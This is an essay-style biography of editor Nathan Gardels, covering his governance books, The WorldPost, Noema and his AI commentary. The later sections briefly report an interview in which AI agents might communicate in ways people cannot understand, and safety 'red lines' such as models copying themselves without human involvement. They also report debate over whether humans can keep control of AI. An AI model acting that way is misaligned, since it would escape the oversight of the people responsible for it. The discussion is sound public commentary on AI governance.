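According to Shen's (2013) review in the LSE Review of Books, the book argues that Chinese leaders can plan for decades, but base their legitimacy on results instead of elections and face too few institutional checks. It argues that American voters can remove their leaders, but that elections reward short-term promises and give organised interests too much influence. Gardels and Berggruen therefore want more accountability in China and more expertise in the West. They point out that the American founders also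 distrusted direct democracy, and balanced it with an appointed Supreme Court and a Senate that state legislatures chose.

Their model government has an appointed upper house and a lower house that citizens elect indirectly through a pyramid of smaller bodies. Power stays local where possible, and more complex decisions go to people with more experience. The citizens' council in the California blueprint was a modest version of the same idea.

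Shen admired the criticism of both systems and the imaginative design, but found little discussion of how to put it into practice. Events in California had already shown how serious that gap was, because the committee did not get its council despite having a willing funder, famous members and access to the governor.

At the book's launch in Washington, Gardels made the bolder claim that a society's system of government largely determines its prosperity, and compared China's progress over thirty years with California's, according to the Aspen Institute's *Nathan Gardels Sounds Off on Finding the Best Governing Structure*. The comparison is weak evidence, since a very poor country can grow for decades by adopting technology that a rich one already has.

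### Renovating Democracy

Digital technology had become central to Gardels and Berggruen's argument by their second book, *Renovating Democracy* (2019). They treat Donald Trump's election and European populism as symptoms of institutions that had failed to deal with globalisation and rapid technological change. They propose three remedies: "participation without populism", "predistribution" of wealth, and a "positive nationalism" that combines defined borders with inclusive values and cooperation abroad.

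The first is a response to social media. Gardels and Berggruen argue that because more people than ever can take part in politics, democracies have a greater need for impartial bodies that establish facts and work out compromises. At an event recorded in the Brookings Institution's *Renovating Democracy* (2019), Gardels gave Ireland as his example. Before its referendum on abortion, a randomly selected assembly of citizens heard experts and both sides of the case over several weeks, and reached a position that voters then supported. This model is more democratic than the appointed council of 2011 because its members are chosen at random rather than by a governor.

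The second remedy is about work. Gardels and Berggruen expect "intelligent machines" to displace labour and depress wages, so that productivity and profits keep growing while fewer people earn a good living from a job. They prefer to give every citizen a share of the capital from the beginning, which they call predistribution, because taxing the winners and paying benefits to everyone else would leave most people without a stake in the machines. They call the policy "universal basic capital" and summarise it as "owning the robots".

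In an interview with The Economist that Gardels reprinted in *Weekend Roundup*, they listed several ways to do it. Everyone could have a savings account invested in something like a mutual fund. Residents could jointly own the ride-sharing service in their neighbourhood. The public could receive shares when a company that benefited from publicly funded research goes on the stock market. People could also receive a "data dividend" when technology companies use personal data.

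At Brookings, Gardels described another proposal under discussion in California. A new company would give 5 to 10% of its shares to a state fund when it registered, in exchange for a tax break. He said such a stake in Google would by then have been worth hundreds of millions of dollars. This was a large underestimate, since Google's parent company was worth more than $800 billion in 2019 and even 5% of that, ignoring any dilution from later share issues, would have been over $40 billion.

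In an introduction reproduced on Nicolas Berggruen's website under the title *Democracy is floundering. We need to fix it or lose it*, The Economist called the book "a romp through all that's going wrong with politics" and credited it with concentrating on solutions. The journalist Indira Lakshmanan, who moderated the Brookings event, challenged Berggruen on the ownership plan. She asked why a founder would not see the 30% public stake he had used as an example as a 30% tax, and how the plan could get past Republicans who would call it socialism. Berggruen answered that people in an advanced society have to share one way or another, and that ownership puts founders and citizens on the same side, while taxation sets them against each other.

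His answer deals with the politics better than the economics. A stake in new companies pays out only if some of them become very valuable, which takes years, and workers who lose their jobs need money sooner. Such a stake also leaves out established companies, which may own many of the machines. The savings accounts would avoid both problems, but somebody would have to pay into them for people who have nothing to save, probably through taxes. The authors accept some of this, since they present predistribution as a complement to redistribution.

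## The WorldPost, Noema and the move into writing on AI, 2014 to 2026

Between his two books with Berggruen, Gardels became founding editor-in-chief of The WorldPost, a daily online publication of world news and commentary that The Huffington Post and the Berggruen Institute (2014) announced on 9 January 2014. Arianna Huffington, who ran The Huffington Post, launched it at Davos on 22 January. In *Covering the World*, Huffington (2014) described more than a year of conversations about it with Berggruen, Gardels and the executive editor, Peter Goodman.

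According to the announcement, Gardels was still editing NPQ, Global Viewpoint and Nobel Laureates Plus in January 2014, so he had not handed over the syndicated services in 2010, although one version of his biography implies that he had. The partners planned to sell WorldPost articles to newspapers through Global Viewpoint, which gave him a third outlet for the same contributors.

### Inside The Huffington Post

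The WorldPost replaced The Huffington Post's World section, so it started with the traffic of a site that had 94 million visitors a month and ten international editions that could republish its articles. After a year, HuffPost put The WorldPost's audience at 28 million monthly views. Many of those readers had probably come for the news rather than for Gardels's contributors.

The institute supplied contacts, and The Huffington Post supplied distribution and reporters, including correspondents in Istanbul and Beijing. The masthead in *Year-End Roundup*, a 2014 WorldPost column now on Noema's website, lists a Huffington Post editor as overseeing the coverage. Gardels was sharing a publication with a newsroom for the first time since the 1980s.

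A press report archived by News Sniffer as *Arianna Huffington announces launch of World Post news website* began, "The 1% are about to get their own publication." Its writer pointed out that many of the contributors were Davos regulars and advisers to Berggruen's institute. The editorial board included Eric Schmidt of Google and Pierre Omidyar, the founder of eBay. HuffPost's anniversary article listed college students in Xi'an and caregivers in Liberia among the contributors, alongside Xi Jinping and the president of the World Bank. The site did publish unknown writers, but the famous ones were its selling point, as they had been for Gardels's earlier publications.

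### The Washington Post partnership

By autumn 2017 The WorldPost had moved to The Washington Post, where it became part of the Global Opinions section. It now consisted of opinion articles, videos and features. Kathleen Miles, the executive editor, ran it day to day from New York and Los Angeles, working with the newspaper's editors. In the Berggruen Institute's announcement, Gardels argued that the media were becoming more national and even tribal as the world grew more interdependent, so that "the information age risks becoming the age of non-communication".

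The announcement is also evidence of a change at the institute. In 2014 the institute said its work was designing better forms of government, with ideas from both East and West. In the announcement, it said it had been founded in 2010 to promote communication about "great transformations", among them artificial intelligence and the biosciences. In its own account of the 2010 meetings, the institute mentions the financial crisis, the troubles of Western democracy and the rise of China, but not AI. It probably took up the subject later and then added it to its description of why it was founded.

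### Noema

The Berggruen Institute replaced The WorldPost with Noema in 2020. In their letter introducing the first print issue, *Noema I* (2020), the editors wrote that they wanted to treat subjects at greater length and with more history than "the immediacy of daily media" allowed. They took the name from an ancient Greek word for "thinking" or "the object of thought". They did not explain why the arrangement with The Washington Post ended or who ended it.

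Some sources date the launch to spring 2020 and others to June. The introduction to the first print issue appeared on 8 June, which is late spring by the calendar, though the issue is labelled "Summer 2020". The website's exact opening date is unclear, but its logo file dates from April, so work on the site had begun by then. According to the biography in Noema's *Kathleen Miles*, she led the team that launched the print and online versions.

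The institute now owned the whole publication and no longer depended on a newspaper's website to reach readers. Noema publishes essays and interviews online and an annual print edition. The editors promised to cover philosophy, the arts, democracy, the digital economy and world politics, and to ask how AI and biotechnology change what a human being is. Much of the first issue was about the pandemic, but several contributors wrote about AI, including Nicole Rigillo, who argued for a right to audit algorithms, and Abeba Birhane and Jelle van Dijk, who worried that misdirected AI ethics would leave the most vulnerable people behind.

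Each print issue has a theme, as NPQ's issues did. Miles's 2021 introduction covered "planetary realism", the 2022 one a convergence of breaking points, the 2023 one the passage that follows a rupture, and the 2024 one the idea of a threshold. Gardels introduced Issue VII, "The Next Axial Age", in August 2026.

He also writes an essay most weeks. His Noema author page lists 15 pieces between 24 July and 6 November 2026, nearly all posted on a Friday. These essays continue the "Weekend Roundup" he wrote for The WorldPost, where he introduced the week's articles and connected them to a larger argument.

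### Owner and publisher

Nicolas Berggruen appeared on Noema's first masthead as publisher and sat on its editorial board with Gardels and Miles. The Huffington Post and The Washington Post had their own editors and their own reputations to protect, and could object to an article, but Noema has no outside partner that can do so.

The editors have linked the magazine to the institute, writing in 2020 that Noema would cover "the range of our institute's concerns". The Berggruen Institute's *An institute exploring the ideas we need for our changing world* calls publishing "a crucial tool" for exploring new ideas. The institute also runs an annual essay competition, with a $50,000 prize for English and another for Chinese, and Noema publishes the winning English essay. The competition's 2026 topic, "A New Axial Age?", was almost the same as the theme of that year's print issue.

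Noema prints disagreement. In the first issue, the French philosopher Régis Debray and the Chinese philosopher Zhao Tingyang debated whether *tianxia*, an ancient Chinese ideal of harmony among all peoples, suits the modern world or is a cover for the next dominant power. In the same issue, the investor Ray Dalio and the economist Joseph Stiglitz discussed whether the public should get a stake in companies it bails out, an idea close to the "universal basic capital" of *Renovating Democracy*. The institute's influence is easier to see in the choice of subjects than in contributors' conclusions. Its money also lets the editors publish long essays that might not attract enough readers to pay for themselves.

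### Robots and jobs

Gardels's early columns on AI were mostly about work. In one WorldPost roundup, probably from 2014 or early 2015, he mentions a series with Singularity University, a Silicon Valley organisation that teaches executives about new technology. According to Noema's copy of the column, the series was about what happens "when smartphones become more intelligent than we are". Gardels was publishing other people's views on AI, and he gave the topic one sentence among items about the Everglades and bamboo bicycles.

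On its first anniversary, in January 2015, The WorldPost announced a series of conferences on how technology would change economies and politics. In *Preparing to Be Disrupted*, Gardels reported on one about the future of work, held at Lancaster House in London, probably later that year. The speakers included Schmidt, the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman and the Japanese robot designer Tomotaka Takahashi. Gardels reported worries that automation could eliminate as many as 47% of current American jobs. The number matches a 2013 estimate by the Oxford researchers Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of the share of jobs machines might be technically able to do, not the share that would disappear.

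Gardels returned to the subject during the Davos meeting of January 2016, citing a World Economic Forum estimate of 5 million jobs lost to automation alongside Oxfam's finding that 62 people owned as much as the poorest half of the world. He argued that technology was empowering some people and dispossessing others, and that the resulting gaps in wealth and power led to fear and violence. *Renovating Democracy* later offered a remedy for the same problem.

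Two other columns went beyond jobs. Gardels's *The End Of (Human) History* introduced an interview with the Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari, who predicted that people would use godlike powers to redesign their own species and create a new one in the form of AI. The column probably dates from around 2016, when Harari's *Homo Deus* came out in English. Gardels explained in another WorldPost column, *Whoever Dominates AI Will Put Their Stamp On The Social Order*, that most robots look nothing like the ones in films. He described them as machines that recognise patterns and perform tasks by processing large amounts of data, and said they were already affecting nearly every part of life. The title presents AI as a question of political power, which had been his subject since the 1980s.

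Miles was working on similar subjects, and in October 2015 she published a piece on the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who predicted that people would develop more complex emotions by connecting their brains to computers. The institute also started a research programme, Transformations of the Human, on how AI and biotechnology change ideas of what a person is. The programme's director, Tobias Rees, joined Noema's first staff as philosophy and art editor.

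### His stated reasons

Gardels has given reasons why AI matters, but in these articles he does not describe how he came to the subject. His most consistent reason, which first appeared in Noema's first issue, was that the pandemic and advances in AI and biotechnology were leading people to ask basic questions, much as they had in the Axial Age. The German philosopher Karl Jaspers used that name for the centuries around 500 BCE, when many of the great religions and philosophies began.

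The order of publication suggests that Gardels came to AI by a more ordinary route. He wrote about globalisation and inequality, and automation became part of that subject while he was working with technology executives who sat on his boards and spoke at his conferences. This is plausible, but he has not confirmed it. His philosophical reason may be as old as his economic one, since religion was also an old interest of his. NPQ had published Czeslaw Milosz on the religious imagination, and The WorldPost's founders had listed the same subject among their plans.

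### The Schmidt interview

By 2024 Gardels was asking about the control of AI systems themselves. He interviewed Eric Schmidt, who had by then left Google, for Noema's *Mapping AI's Rapid Advance*, which Noema's contributor page for Schmidt dates to 21 May 2024.

Schmidt expected three developments to change the world within a few years. AI models would be able to take in prompts of unlimited length, so that a user could feed each answer back in and work through a problem in a thousand steps. Agents would form hypotheses, test them in a laboratory and learn from the results. Programs would write software on request. He thought someone might have to "pull the plug" once agents began communicating in ways that people could not understand.

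Gardels asked whether governments ought to regulate AI before it reached that point. Schmidt replied that Western governments were mostly doing the right thing, and that shareholders and the threat of lawsuits would restrain well-run Western companies. He was more worried about open models, which anyone can download and alter. Gardels then cited the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li's concern that companies had far more money for research than universities, and asked whether Schmidt trusted the companies to be transparent enough to regulate. Schmidt said "trust, but verify", and proposed that private firms do the verifying, with AI systems checking other AI systems because the job was too big for people alone.

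Schmidt did not explain how people who cannot tell what a new model knows could tell whether the AI checking it is reliable, and Gardels did not ask him. Gardels also did not mention in his questions that Schmidt had served on the Think Long Committee, the 21st Century Council and The WorldPost's editorial board. Readers would have found this useful, since Schmidt was defending the industry he came from.

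Schmidt thought American developers were about two years ahead of China's. He was taking part in informal talks with Chinese counterparts, which Henry Kissinger had helped to start, and suggested a "no-surprise rule" under which each country would tell the other before training something completely new. Gardels compared this to an Open Skies arrangement between the United States and the Soviet Union during the Cold War, and Schmidt agreed. But the two countries had no such arrangement during the Cold War. The Soviet Union rejected President Eisenhower's Open Skies proposal in 1955, and the treaty of that name was not signed until 1992, after the Soviet Union had broken up.

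Gardels interviewed Harari again around the publication of Harari's *Nexus* in September 2024. In *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, Harari argued that AI is an "alien agent", not a tool. Gardels began with Harari's view that shared stories let people act together, and quoted Debray on how Charles de Gaulle had revived France with a national myth. He approached AI through the question of what holds a country together, much as he had approached nationalism with Isaiah Berlin.

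### The Venice meeting

In September 2024, Chinese and Western AI scientists met at the Casa dei Tre Oci, the institute's house in Venice. It was the third of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which the Safe AI Forum runs. The first two were at Ditchley Park in England and in Beijing. The participants included Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, who have both won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, as well as Stuart Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu. Gardels wrote about the meeting but does not mention taking part. His article places the first dialogue at Bletchley Park instead of Ditchley Park, probably because the British government held an AI summit at Bletchley at about the same time.

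Gardels, in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, printed the group's three recommendations in full:

- Governments should set up an international body to bring their AI safety authorities together. It would make sure that countries adopt basic measures such as registering models, and could later make access to markets depend on meeting global standards.
- Developers should have to show their own governments that a system will not cross "red lines", such as copying itself without human involvement or helping to build weapons of mass destruction. As a model approached a red line, the developer would have to make a detailed case that it was safe.
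- Governments, companies and philanthropists should pay for independent research on safety and on ways to verify what developers claim. The funding should eventually equal a third of spending on AI research and development.

Gardels compared the meeting to the Pugwash conferences, which began in 1957 and where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed nuclear weapons and influenced several arms control treaties. He wrote that commercial and military competition had put AI in the hands of "the most ambitious and least cautious". He thought only disinterested scientists who knew the technology from the inside had a chance of correcting this.

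He justified printing the recommendations in full by calling them the "first-ever consensus" of leading scientists from East and West on regulating AI as a global public good. That exaggerates how new the agreement was, because the recommendations cite red lines agreed at an earlier meeting in the same series, in Beijing. The comparison with Pugwash is more useful, though it also shows that the scientists still needed governments to act. Governments had to negotiate and sign the nuclear treaties, and Schmidt had told Gardels a few months earlier that neither the United States nor China had a proposal it could act on.

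### The next Axial Age

In August 2026, Gardels returned to the comparison he had made in Noema's first issue. *Introducing Noema Issue VII* (Gardels, 2026) argued that AI, genetic engineering and synthetic biology were reviving religious and ethical thought when people had lost trust in inherited faiths and institutions. Gardels drew on several scholars to explain the first Axial Age. Iron tools had made farming more productive and war more destructive, and had pulled people out of small, close communities. Gardels called memories stored in writing "the first cloud technology", and the philosopher Charles Taylor thought that writing then let people reflect on texts and share ideas far beyond their tribe.

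The comparison is more useful for choosing essays than for forecasting. Writing was more than two thousand years old when the Axial Age began, so on this account a technology could exist that long before it changed how people thought about ethics. Gardels partly allows for this by also citing war and the growth of cities as causes. But the delay makes it hard to argue that a new set of shared beliefs should appear soon after AI.

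On 29 September, Noema (2026) published a reading list of ten of its essays on AI, signed collectively by the editors. An entry with the same description appeared under Gardels's name on 23 October.

In his 9 October essay, *We Are Already Post-Human*, Gardels (2026) observed that people everywhere were asking whether humans could control AI, and replied that they should first ask what "human" means. He relied on the literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles, who argues that people have never been self-contained, since they need the bacteria in their gut. She argues that advanced societies now need computers just as much, because without them nobody could move food or fly aircraft. Hayles concludes that people and machines already share their thinking and decisions. Gardels added the view of Kevin Kelly, a co-founder of Wired magazine, that humans and machines are already gradually merging.

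Gardels wrote that this partnership blurs "the line of who or what is in control", but people can depend on something and still control it. A city depends completely on its power station, and engineers can still shut the station down. The Venice scientists wanted independent audits, early warnings and the ability to shut down a model safely, all of which require somebody outside the system to be in charge of it. People's dependence on computers does not show whether they can keep that kind of authority over an AI.

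Hayles and Kelly both made their arguments on the podcast Futurology, where Nils Gilman, Noema's first deputy editor, interviewed Kelly. Gardels still works much as he did at NPQ, finding people with a strong idea and putting them into conversation.

AI remains one of several subjects in his column. In autumn 2026 he also wrote about the weaknesses of consumer democracies and how governments draw on a country's deeper culture. On 20 November, in *The Shenzhen Summit Supplants Yalta*, Gardels (2026) argued that a meeting of Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin pointed to a world divided into spheres of influence, disagreeing with commentators who had dismissed it as a photo opportunity.
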